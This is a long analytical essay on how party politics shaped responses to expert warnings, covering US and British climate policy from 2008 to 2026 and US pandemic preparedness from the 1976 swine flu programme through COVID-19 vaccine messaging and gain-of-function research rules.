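Newt Gingrich, a former Republican speaker of the House, made a much smaller gesture in 2008, when he sat on a sofa in front of the Capitol with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker, in a television advertisement calling for action on climate change. He seemed an ideal unexpected messenger, but Gore's own campaign group had paid for the advertisement. In 2011, while seeking the Republican presidential nomination, Gingrich called it probably the dumbest thing he had done in recent years. Sceptical conservatives could now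 treat his endorsement as a mistake, and ambitious politicians could see that it had hurt him.

Religious and military leaders did not have to win Republican primaries, and they could speak to conservatives about protecting creation or the armed forces without mentioning Gore. In 2006, 86 evangelical leaders signed a statement calling for action on climate change, and in 2007 a board of retired generals and admirals described warming as a "threat multiplier" that could make unstable regions more dangerous. But other evangelicals organised against the 2006 statement.

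Inglis set up a group in 2012, now called republicEn, to promote conservative climate policies. In June 2021 John Curtis, a Republican congressman from Utah, founded the Conservative Climate Caucus in the House. Its members accepted that industry had contributed to climate change but said that fossil fuels could be a major part of the solution, so the caucus offered Republicans a different remedy as well as different speakers.

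### A field test of conservative messengers

Matthew Goldberg of Yale University and colleagues tested this approach outside the laboratory. In *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (2021), they reported on a month of online advertisements in the summer of 2019, in two closely contested congressional districts near St. Louis and Atlanta. The researchers had helped to develop the videos, which featured four speakers:

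- Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical climate scientist
- Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general, who talked about military bases threatened by rising seas
- Inglis, who said that climate solutions need not mean bigger government
- Jerry Taylor, a Republican who ran the Niskanen Center, a think tank, and had formerly argued against climate action

The researchers randomly assigned zip codes to receive the advertisements or not. Within the chosen areas, an advertising company aimed them at conservatives who were neither alarmed about climate change nor dismissive of it, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021). People in the treatment group received about seven videos each on average. The team surveyed 1,600 residents beforehand and a different 1,600 afterwards, including 540 Republicans. The Journalist's Resource gives these results from the second survey:

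| Republicans who said that global warming | With advertisements | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| is happening | 40% | 33% | 7 points |
| is caused by humans | 29% | 19% | 10 points |
| will harm future generations | 41% | 25% | 16 points |

Grist adds that worry about global warming rose by 13 points among Republicans who had seen the videos. These are large effects for advertisements that people saw while scrolling through Facebook. But if about half of the 540 Republicans were in each group, the margin of error on a 7-point difference is about 8 points, so chance could explain the first result. Chance is a less likely explanation for the other two. All three are less certain because whole zip codes, rather than individuals, were assigned to each group.

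Democrats' views shifted almost as much. In areas with the advertisements, 93% of Democrats said that warming was happening, compared with 87% elsewhere, and 85% blamed humans, compared with 76%. If the advertisements had worked mainly because a general and a Republican congressman persuaded Republicans, Democrats should have shifted less. Some people may have responded to frequent reminders that warming is real, rather than to who delivered them.

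The design also did not separate the speakers from what they said. No group of Republicans saw a liberal scientist make the same points about military bases or small government, so Inglis may have been persuasive because he was a conservative or because he offered a remedy that conservatives liked. The experiment measured opinions soon after a single month of advertising. As Grist notes, the campaign might not work in strongly Republican areas, and people who say they care more will not necessarily vote differently. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* lists a communications firm and two foundations as funders.

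Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute reanalysed the data in *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021). They reproduced the 7-point effect on Republicans, then trained a model to predict who would respond well or badly. Among the tenth of people with the worst predicted response, belief in warming was 45 points lower with the advertisements than without. In the most responsive tenth, it was 64 points higher. People who responded badly tended to be white and middle-aged, while those who responded well tended to be younger and non-white.

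Those figures are probably too extreme. Harinen and colleagues created each trial dataset by drawing people from the original survey with replacement, so the same person could appear several times, and only then split it into training and test sets. More than half of the people in a typical test set would also have been in the training set, so the model was partly predicting answers it had been trained on. A simpler analysis in the same paper found an effect of about −1 point among white respondents, which is indistinguishable from zero. That is weak evidence of a backlash, but it raises doubts about using these advertisements on the voters who dominate the Republican Party.

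Lead author Goldberg was more optimistic, telling BusinessLIVE (2021), "I think the big takeaway is ... that it works." The national trend since then has not been encouraging, although nobody ran the campaign on a scale that could have changed it. The clearest sign of change among Republicans is the difference by age. In a March 2026 poll, nearly half of right-leaning Americans under 30 said the United States was doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of Republicans over 50, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

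### Acting through one party

By 2022 Democrats had given up on winning enough Republican votes for a large climate law. They passed the Inflation Reduction Act through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve tax and spending measures by a simple majority. The Senate passed it 51–50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie, and the House passed it 220–207. No Republican in either chamber voted for it, including the members of Curtis's caucus.

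The law provided about $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly as tax credits. It did not tax carbon or cap emissions, partly because Democrats needed the vote of Joe Manchin, a senator from coal-producing West Virginia. Subsidies should provoke less solution aversion among conservatives than a carbon tax, but the vote still split entirely by party. However, Republicans had other reasons to oppose the bill, which also raised taxes on large companies and let the government negotiate some drug prices.

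Thirty-four years after Hansen's testimony, the Democrats, the party most closely associated with the warning, passed the largest climate law in American history. That association did not prevent the law and may have helped it pass, because Democratic voters expected their leaders to act. Three years later, Republicans controlled Congress and the White House and used the same procedure to reverse much of the law through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025.

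The new law ended three tax credits for electric vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). The National Law Review lists the dates on which credits ended, and the law firm Cravath and the energy policy institute EESI explain what remained.

| Tax credit | After the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| New, used and commercial electric vehicles | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
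| Vehicle charging equipment | Ended on 30 June 2026 |
| Wind and solar power | Only for projects that began construction within a year of the law or enter service by the end of 2027 |
| New nuclear, geothermal and hydropower | Available to projects that begin construction by the end of 2033 |
| Carbon capture and existing nuclear plants | Left in place |
| Clean transport fuels | Extended to the end of 2029 |

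Congress also kept the rules that let companies sell their credits and let tax-exempt bodies receive the money directly. It added restrictions on projects with ties to certain foreign countries, which may make some of the remaining credits hard to use.

The credits that survived mostly support industries with Republican allies. Oil companies are interested in carbon capture, farm states produce biofuels, and many conservatives have long favoured nuclear power. Wind, solar and electric cars had become symbols of Democratic climate policy. A bipartisan law might not have protected them. Congress created the wind credit in 1992 under George H. W. Bush and greatly increased the solar credit in 2005 under George W. Bush, but Republicans still cut both short. A technology's current political label seems to have mattered more than which party first supported it.

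Local economic interests partly protected the law, because much of the new investment was going to places that Republicans represented. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote to defend the energy credits, and four Republican senators, including Curtis, did the same in April. The senators helped to soften the cuts, but only two House Republicans and three Republican senators voted against the whole bill. Republicans also wanted the money to pay for tax cuts, which gave them a reason to end the credits even if they did not dispute climate science.

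The courts have not settled what happens to some of the 2022 law's grants. In August 2026, according to *En Banc D.C. Circuit Stays Mandate Of Split Ruling* (Mealey's, 2026), the full federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order that stopped the EPA from ending grants under the National Clean Investment Fund. The court then put its ruling on hold so that the EPA could appeal to the Supreme Court.

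### The endangerment finding and the five dissenting scientists

Democratic presidents had another way to act without Republican votes. The Clean Air Act, whose low threshold for action had helped bring about the ozone treaty, also requires the EPA to regulate pollution from new vehicles that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Nineteen organisations asked the agency in 1999 to apply this to greenhouse gases. The Bush administration refused in 2003, Massachusetts and other states sued, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants. The EPA issued its endangerment finding in December 2009, and limits on vehicle emissions followed. Opponents in Congress introduced resolutions to overturn the finding, but none became law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026).

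On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump ordered the EPA to review the finding. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright later chose five scientists for a Climate Working Group, shortly after the White House had dismissed more than 400 researchers working on the next national climate assessment. The group's report, published in July, questioned how severe warming would be. One member, Steven Koonin, had been an under secretary in Obama's Energy Department, which might have made him an unexpected messenger. But *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reported that emails showed officials had asked the group to supply a scientific case for the repeal. When officials choose experts to support a decision, a listener learns very little from their support.

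The EPA relied heavily on the report when it proposed the repeal that July. The National Academies responded with a 135-page assessment, which concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued over the working group's secrecy. The government disbanded the group and later stopped contesting the claim that it had broken a transparency law, as E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reports. On 30 January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had formed the group unlawfully (Bloomberg Government, *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares*, 2026).

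Two weeks later the EPA repealed the finding anyway, along with every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) states in a footnote that the agency did not rely on the working group's report for any part of the decision. It mainly argues that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure, so Congress would have to authorise limits on greenhouse gases. It also argues that the limits are futile because, by its estimate, eliminating all emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by only about 0.037°C by 2100.

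Dropping the scientific argument made the repeal easier to defend, since judges would not have to choose between five scientists and the National Academies. It could also make the repeal last longer, because a later administration could replace a scientific judgement with its own but could not overturn a Supreme Court ruling that the law gives the agency no such power.

The order of events suggests that the dissenting scientists did not cause the policy. Trump ordered the review months before they wrote their report, and his administration completed the repeal after abandoning the report. Cost was not a straightforward reason either. Guillén and Chemnick found that, in the EPA's main estimate, the repeal would cost nearly $1.5 trillion, largely in extra fuel and maintenance, and save $1.3 trillion. The agency did find a net benefit under different assumptions about fuel prices or about how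 much drivers care about future fuel bills.

The repeal took effect in April 2026. Massachusetts and 24 other states and territories are among those suing over it. On 5 October the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the repeal during the case, or to pause the case while the EPA reviewed requests to reconsider the repeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. The court gave the parties 30 days to propose a schedule for written arguments, so it will not rule soon on whether the repeal is lawful. In September the EPA also repealed its greenhouse gas standards for power plants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the combined rollbacks will cost more than five times what they save, once damage to health and the climate is included.

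Republican voters did not clearly demand any of this. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions* reports a 2026 poll in which 76% of liberal and moderate Republicans and 45% of conservative Republicans supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. People often support policies in surveys without caring much about them, but these figures make it hard to argue that the administration was simply obeying its voters.

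### Britain's shared law

British Conservatives, by contrast, supported action on climate change for most of the same period. After becoming party leader in 2005, David Cameron used the environment to change the party's image, and in 2006 he backed a call by the campaign group Friends of the Earth for a climate law, before the Labour government had agreed to one. The Climate Change Act of 2008 committed Britain to cutting its emissions by 80% from 1990 levels by 2050. It also set up an independent committee to advise on five-year emissions limits, called carbon budgets. The House of Commons passed the bill by 463 votes to 3.

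British Conservatives kept supporting climate policy after the 2009 email theft, even though the emails came from a British university and gave them at least as much reason as American Republicans to doubt the scientists. This suggests that such doubts were not enough to turn conservatives against climate policy. The Conservatives entered government in May 2010 and kept the Act, and in 2011 their coalition with the Liberal Democrats accepted a demanding carbon budget for the 2020s. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government tightened the 2050 target to net zero, meaning that Britain would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emitted. The Commons approved the change without a formal vote.

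Party leaders' choices explain this difference better than the politics of the experts. Both countries had the same IPCC reports, and nothing suggests that British climate scientists were more conservative than American ones. But Britain had also given up most of its coal by 2008, and its Conservatives depended less on the votes of coal and oil regions than Republicans did. Cameron's choice was therefore politically easier than it would have been for an American conservative.

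The agreement lasted until costs became a bigger political issue. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, delayed a ban on new petrol cars in 2023, after energy prices soared. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, who had become party leader after the Conservatives' defeat in the 2024 election, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if the party returned to power. She said that climate change was real but that the Act was making energy too expensive. May called the pledge a "catastrophic mistake".

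Badenoch made her pledge while losing voters to Reform UK, a party further to the right that already opposed net zero. Her reasons had little to do with who was giving the warning, and British scientists had not moved to the left. Her pledge and Inglis's defeat suggest a limit on how freely leaders can choose. They can give their supporters a cue, as Cameron did, but they can lose votes to a rival for doing so.

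## Pandemic warnings, 1976–2026: shared concern before COVID-19, division after it

In February 1976 the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, tested samples from army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and found a swine flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. One recruit had died, and blood tests suggested that the virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 others. People under 50 had no antibodies against it.

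The CDC's director, David Sencer, had a rare chance to order a vaccine before a pandemic began, but he had to act quickly. Manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and they were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have stopped production for months. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), by two of the officials in charge, describes the memo Sencer sent to the health secretary in March. It set out four options and recommended making enough vaccine for everyone, arguing that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

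The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg later studied the episode for Joseph Califano, health secretary under President Carter. In their chapter *Reflections*, they report how the epidemiologist Reuel Stallones explained the experts' reasoning to them:

| | Pandemic | No pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate everyone | Health protected | Health protected |
| Do nothing | Avoidable illness and death | Health protected |

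Vaccination looks right whatever the odds of a pandemic, because only one of the four outcomes is bad. This depends on the assumption, in the top right-hand box, that vaccinating millions of people against a disease that never arrives does no harm.

### Ford and the election-year suspicion

President Ford was fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination when the proposal reached him. His aides saw no political gain in it, and one told him it was a "no-win position politically", because if no pandemic came people would remember their sore arms, and if one did no effort would seem enough. According to the chapter *Ford Announces*, he then summoned a group of experts, including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines. All of them raised their hands in favour. Ford offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who wanted to raise doubts privately, but nobody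 came. Several of the experts thought the meeting was staged, and one later regretted having said nothing. On 24 March Ford announced the programme with Salk and Sabin beside him and asked Congress for $135 million.

Two White House correspondents looked into whether the decision was political. John Cochran of NBC questioned Ford's political advisers and found none who was enthusiastic about the plan. Robert Pierpoint of CBS heard from experts inside the CDC that mass vaccination was unjustified and that Sencer must be under some "political" pressure from above. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that doctors often call anything unscientific "political", but the CBS journalists took the word to mean the election and distrusted the programme from then on.

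Cochran's evidence on motive is better, since he asked the people who would have known about an electoral plan. The suspicion spread anyway. TIME's *Medicine: Flap over Swine Flu* quotes the Democratic senator Warren Magnuson joking that when officials lined Americans up for their shots, "they might have 'em vote at the same time". Yet the Democratic-controlled Congress approved the money in about three weeks.

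Insurance was a bigger obstacle, because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits and 100 million doses stayed in vats. Members of Congress had little sympathy for either industry, and nobody had reported a new case of swine flu for six months. Fear of an unrelated disease then did more to get a liability bill passed than either party's view of Ford. On 1 August newspapers began to report a deadly respiratory illness among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. According to the chapter *Legislation*, a House subcommittee approved a bill the next day that would let people sue the government instead of the manufacturers. When tests ruled out swine flu on 5 August, the full committee stopped work on the bill. Ford complained in public, and Edward Kennedy, a Democrat who had been attacking him over health insurance, moved a version through the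 Senate. It became law on 12 August.

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three people over 70, all with heart disease, died shortly after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Nine states suspended vaccination, although investigators found no link between the vaccine and the deaths. Ford and his family got their shots on television, and weekly vaccinations rose from 2.4 million during the Pittsburgh scare to 6.4 million in mid-November, according to *Starting and Stopping*. Then doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that causes paralysis, in people who had recently had the vaccine. On 16 December officials suspended the programme, which had vaccinated more than 40 million Americans.

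The surveillance study *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* found 532 patients who had developed the syndrome after a recent vaccination. It estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 in all. Such a risk would have been easy to justify if a pandemic had occurred.

### What Neustadt and Fineberg concluded

Writing in the *New York Times*, Harry Schwartz blamed the "fiasco" partly on political expediency. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that this "overplays the politics". They believed that several officials had pursued their own agendas with the 1918 pandemic in mind, and that Sencer had needlessly tied the urgent decision to order vaccine to the less urgent decision to use it. He could have stockpiled the vaccine and set a trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Russell Alexander,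 a CDC adviser, had asked what evidence would make officials change course. The officials never answered him or invited him to meet Ford.

Neustadt and Fineberg also thought that Ford, as a candidate in the primaries, had "no credibility to spare" and had to rely on that of Salk and the CDC. His aides had discussed the programme's risks to him, but nobody had asked whether his sponsorship might harm the programme. Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar agreed that Ford's prominent role had been a mistake and had added to suspicion, but they still defended the choice to err on the side of overreaction.

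So the programme acquired a weak political label, but Democrats in Congress twice voted to support it. The false alarm did more lasting harm than the label. Neustadt and Fineberg expected the CDC's next proposals in preventive medicine to bring accusations of crying "wolf", which people of any party could make. Califano, the health secretary under a Democratic president, dismissed Sencer.

### Agreement without much preparation

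In 2005 scientists were watching H5N1, a bird flu that had killed people in Asia and might start spreading from person to person. In June, Barack Obama and Richard Lugar, senators from opposite parties, wrote a joint article about the danger. In October the Senate adopted an $8 billion spending proposal from Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, by voice vote, according to California Healthline's *Senate Approves $8B To Fund Avian Flu Preparedness Efforts*.

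Days later President George W. Bush asked for slightly less, $7.1 billion. *Bush asks $7.1 billion to prepare for flu pandemic* (2005), from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that $2.8 billion of this would go towards growing vaccine in cells instead of eggs. The goal was to make enough for every American within six months of a pandemic's start. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2005) also lists $251 million for detecting and containing outbreaks abroad.

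The parties did quarrel over who should pay if a vaccine injured someone, much as in 1976. Republicans attached a broad shield against lawsuits to a defence bill. The Los Angeles Times' *GOP’s Flu Plan Would Shield Makers* reports that public health advocates worried this old dispute would delay the preparations. Kennedy, Harkin and Chris Dodd called the shield "a Christmas present to the drug industry". They objected that the remedy served the industry's interests, but none of them disputed the threat. CIDRAP's *Pandemic funding, liability shield clear Congress* (2005) reports that Congress passed the shield along with $3.8 billion, a little over half of Bush's request. The Federation of American Scientists' *Harkin Amendment for Avian Flu funding passes!* records that the following year the Senate backed another $2.3 billion, proposed by Harkin, in a bill to fund the Iraq war.

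A permanent law, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, followed in December 2006. The text of the U.S. Senate's *S. 3678* (2006) lists four Republican and three Democratic sponsors, including Kennedy. Both chambers passed the bill by unanimous consent, according to the legislative record *Senate Bills*. The law created an agency called BARDA to fund the development of vaccines and drugs that companies would not pursue on their own.

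The clearest attempt to keep biological threats out of party politics came in 2014, when Joseph Lieberman and Tom Ridge founded a study panel, later called the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Lieberman had been Al Gore's running mate in 2000, and Ridge had been George W. Bush's secretary of homeland security. Their 2015 report made 33 recommendations, and the Republican chairman of the Senate committee that heard them promised his support. CIDRAP's *Panel report recommends blueprint for fixing biodefense gaps* quotes Lieberman's complaint about federal biodefense that "No one is driving this bus". Ridge told the senators that four earlier commissions since 2001 had changed little.

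In 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *On Pandemic Anniversary, Commission Finds U.S. Remains at Catastrophic Biological Risk* reviewed the 87 actions the commission had proposed. The government had completed 3, taken some action on 56 and none on 22. It had taken up the other 6 as emergency measures after COVID-19 arrived.

Political labels cannot explain this, because the warning hardly had one. Healy and Malhotra offer another explanation in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), which compares election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Voters may be less short-sighted than this, since later research, summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster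 preparedness just as much as relief*, found more support for preparedness than legislators assume. But if legislators believe that voters do not care about preparedness, they will act much as they would if that were true.

The Strategic National Stockpile, the government's emergency store of medical supplies, lost money in a partisan fight over overall federal spending, and neither party had made defending it a priority. It did not replace the masks it handed out during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. For 2012, the Obama administration asked for $655 million and Congress provided $534 million, according to PolitiFact. ProPublica traces the cut to Republicans elected in the Tea Party wave, who had forced sweeping spending reductions, though members of both parties voted for it. The administration then proposed cutting the stockpile's budget by about $48 million for 2013, PolitiFact reports.

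An uncontroversial warning can therefore lead quickly to new laws, while the programs they create still have trouble getting funded every year afterwards. Pandemic preparedness had supporters in both parties, but they were less willing to fight for a budget than the committed supporters of climate action in one party.

### Party leaders and COVID-19

That agreement ended within weeks of the first American COVID-19 cases. President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in March 2020 that he liked to play the danger down. *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information* summarises a study by Jon Green and colleagues of what members of Congress were posting on Twitter at the time. Democrats wrote more about threats to public health and workers, and Republicans more about China, businesses and reopening the economy. A statistical model could identify the author's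 party from a post's wording 76% of the time, though always guessing "Democrat" would have been right more than half the time, because Democrats posted more often. The parties differed mostly in emphasis, and many posts would have suited either one. *Meaningful messaging* (Box-Steffensmeier and Moses, 2021) found that the parties also differed in tone, and that tone affected how widely a message spread.

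Canada had the same virus and similar restrictions, but Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues found agreement across parties among both politicians and the public (*A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, 2020). This supports the view that American leaders caused much of the split in the United States. Geography probably contributed too, because the first large American outbreaks were in heavily Democratic cities such as New York. Many Republicans therefore lost work or closed their churches before they knew anyone who was ill.

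Public health experts then gave their critics an example of apparent bias. In June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd, more than 1,200 health professionals and others signed an open letter supporting protests against racism. They called the protests vital to public health and asked for masks and other precautions, but said they did not extend the same tolerance to protests against stay-at-home orders. They had an argument, since racism does affect health and the marches were outdoors. But people who had missed funerals on expert advice could reasonably conclude that the advice depended on the protesters' cause. The division was already visible in March, but the letter made the accusation of bias much easier to believe, as did *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden that October.

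Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, lost Republican trust even faster. In polls by the health research organisation KFF, the share of Republicans who trusted him for information on the virus fell from about three-quarters in the spring of 2020 to less than half by September, while Democrats' trust remained high. Trump repeatedly criticised him during those months.

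Polls about Fauci may exaggerate how far people ignored him, since they could evidently dislike him as a public figure and still take his word about a vaccine. *Endorsements vs. information* reports experiments on how endorsements affected people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. About two-thirds of a control group already intended to get one. In October 2020, an endorsement from Fauci raised vaccination intention by 5.5 percentage points, with no difference between the parties. One from Trump lowered it by 9 points on average and widened the gap between the parties. When people saw both, Fauci's endorsement cancelled out the harm done by Trump's.

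Trump's endorsement backfired partly because he wanted a vaccine before the election, and Democrats, too, discounted a source with an obvious motive. In the October 2020 vice-presidential debate, Kamala Harris said she would take a vaccine if doctors recommended it, but not just because Trump told her to.

### The critics' case

On 4 October 2020, three epidemiologists and health researchers, Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, published the Great Barrington Declaration. They argued that lockdowns and school closures were doing serious harm, especially to poorer people and children. They wrote that governments should protect the old and vulnerable and let everyone else live normally and build immunity through infection. A libertarian think tank hosted the declaration, and members of the Trump administration welcomed it.

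Ten days later 80 researchers replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum. They objected that vulnerable people could not be isolated from the rest of society, and that nobody knew how long immunity would last. Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had meanwhile emailed Fauci to call the three "fringe" and ask for a "devastating" published rebuttal. Many scientists thought the proposal was dangerous, but an official who controlled a large share of American research money was a poor choice to organise the response. Because of the email, many conservatives later came to believe that the apparent consensus was partly enforced.

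The first vaccines arrived two months after the Great Barrington Declaration. Letting the virus spread in autumn 2020 would have killed many people whom vaccination could soon have protected, so the declaration was badly wrong on timing. Its case for open schools was stronger. Many Democratic-run cities kept schools closed well into 2021, after much of Europe had reopened them, and American pupils' mathematics scores fell by record amounts.

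The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee made a broader criticism in *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They found that death rates before vaccines were available had differed little between Republican and Democratic states, although Democratic states had kept restrictions longer. They also noted that official plans written before 2020 had included doubts about whether such measures would work. Comparisons between states cannot settle whether the restrictions saved lives, because people often stayed at home without orders and the virus reached different places at different times. Still, the criticism does not depend on dislike of scientists, and Macedo and Lee accused experts of dismissing it because of who was making it.

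After vaccines became available, discounting warnings on partisan grounds led to deaths. Jacob Wallace and colleagues (2023) matched voter registrations with death records in Florida and Ohio. They found little difference in excess death rates between Republicans and Democrats before every adult could get a vaccine, but afterward the rate was 43% higher among Republicans. A Republican could have been right to doubt the school closures and still have died from extending that doubt to the vaccine.

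### Republican messengers for the vaccine

Republican politicians had at first claimed the vaccine as their own success. *Partisan Differences in Legislators' Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter* examined 14,519 posts from 2020 by state and federal legislators. Republicans were more likely to use words such as "record time" and to praise Operation Warp Speed, Trump's programme to develop vaccines quickly. But by the spring of 2021, unvaccinated Republicans were much less willing than unvaccinated Democrats to get vaccinated. Three groups of researchers tested whether Republican messengers could persuade unvaccinated Republicans.

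Sophia Pink and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned unvaccinated Republicans to see a vaccine endorsement from Republican leaders, one from Democratic leaders, or neutral material. Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, compared a video of Trump recommending the vaccine with a video of an expert giving facts. Bradley Larsen and colleagues (2023) measured vaccinations rather than survey answers. In October 2021 they turned clips of Trump praising the vaccine on Fox News into a 27-second YouTube advertisement and ran it in randomly chosen counties.

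| Study | Who received the Republican message | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pink and colleagues | Some of 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans | Intentions 7.0% higher than after the Democratic endorsement and 5.7% higher than with neutral material |
| Robertson and colleagues | Some of 387 unvaccinated Trump voters | 85% more likely to answer "yes" as opposed to "no" than a control group |
| Larsen and colleagues | YouTube users in 1,014 counties | About 104,000 more vaccinations, at just under $1 each |

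The 85% is an increase in the odds of saying yes, so the share of people who said yes rose by less. If 20% of the control group said yes, for example, the share with Trump's video would be about 32%. With fewer than 400 people divided among three groups, the true effect could also have been much smaller. The expert's video made no clear difference.

Pink and colleagues also found some backlash. Republicans who saw the Democratic endorsement were less willing to encourage other people to get vaccinated than Republicans who saw no endorsement.

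Larsen's trial is the most convincing because it measured what people did. The estimated effect was 103 extra vaccinations per county, not enough to close the gap between the parties, but few public health campaigns are as cheap. Unlike the climate advertisements near St. Louis and Atlanta, the campaign asked for a single free action that people could take the same week. None of the three trials shows that listeners came to trust scientists in general.

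Trump's influence also had limits. When he recommended the vaccine at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, part of the crowd booed, and he said less about it afterwards. Biden, by then president, was urging Americans to get vaccinated, and his administration soon announced mandates for many workers. The division has lasted. *Partisan differences in healthcare decision-making*, published in July 2026, notes that party predicts COVID-19 vaccination better than education, race or health insurance does.

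### Warnings about laboratory accidents

Other scientists had warned that research itself might start a pandemic. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That July the Cambridge Working Group, which included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, called for limits on experiments that could make dangerous viruses more transmissible until someone had properly weighed the risks. Researchers who considered the work safe and necessary formed a rival group to defend it.

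Three months later, in October, the Obama administration paused federal funding for such experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. Almost nobody outside the field had an opinion on the subject, and neither party had made it a cause. The warning had come from insiders who understood the experiments, and recent accidents at government laboratories had made it hard to ignore. The Trump administration lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a system for reviewing individual projects. That decision also attracted little partisan attention.

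Concern about laboratory risks became associated with the political right in 2020. COVID-19 had first appeared in Wuhan, a city with a leading coronavirus laboratory, and the Republican senator Tom Cotton publicly asked whether the outbreak was connected to the laboratory. Twenty-seven scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* on 19 February condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak had helped to organise the letter without disclosing that his organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, had funded research at the Wuhan laboratory. *The Lancet* published a fuller statement of his interests in 2021. After Trump endorsed the laboratory theory in spring 2020, many journalists and scientists treated it as a right-wing excuse for his own failures.

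They had some reason to be wary, since Trump would have blamed China whether or not the laboratory was responsible. His support was therefore very weak evidence for the theory, but many people wrongly treated it as evidence against it. Some scientists later said they had kept quiet to avoid being associated with Trump.

In May 2021 Lipsitch and 17 other scientists, none of whom was likely to be taken for a Trump supporter, wrote in *Science* that the virus could have come from either a laboratory accident or animals. Within two weeks Biden announced that he had ordered intelligence agencies to report on its origin in 90 days. New press reports about illness among the Wuhan laboratory's staff had also added to the pressure for an inquiry. The agencies still disagree. Those that favour a laboratory accident mostly do so with low confidence, and many virologists think that the virus came from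 animals sold at a Wuhan market.

The issue's association with Republicans sped action once they returned to power, though it produced a ban faster than the detailed rules that laboratories need. On 5 May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives viruses new abilities, in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight. He also paused the riskiest work at home. But the Biden administration had already written a stricter review policy in 2024, due to take effect the day after Trump's order, and had cut off EcoHealth's funding after criticism from both parties. Trump's order gave officials 120 days to replace the Biden policy, but they missed the deadline.

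No party backed the 2014 warning, but it got its first response in three months. People spent most of the five years between Cotton's remarks and Trump's order arguing about the origin of COVID-19. Regulating the experiments didn't require settling that question, because a laboratory could cause the next pandemic even if COVID-19 came from a market.

### Preparedness in 2026

The 2006 law outlasted several changes of government, and Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019, but some of its provisions expired in September 2023. Leaders of both parties included a renewal in a spending package in December 2024, then dropped it after Elon Musk and Trump attacked the package as a whole. As with the stockpile, a dispute over other issues set back pandemic policy. According to an analysis reposted in February by The Republic of Agora (2026), every administration since 1996 has published a plan for biological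 threats. Congress has never fully funded one, and no administration has fully carried one out.

Vaccine policy has divided the parties more directly. In August 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a nephew of the senator who had co-sponsored the 2006 law, began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects funded by BARDA, the agency that the law had created. The projects were worth almost $500 million. mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions that the body uses to make part of the virus. Manufacturers can redesign them within weeks, which makes them the most obvious way to reach Bush's goal of a vaccine for everyone within six months. Kennedy argued that they protect poorly against respiratory infections. The COVID-19 vaccines' protection against infection did fade quickly, but their protection against severe illness lasted longer, and that matters more in a pandemic. Warp Speed had been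 one of Trump's main achievements, but mRNA technology had become associated with Democrats, as had the wind and solar credits that earlier Republican presidents signed.

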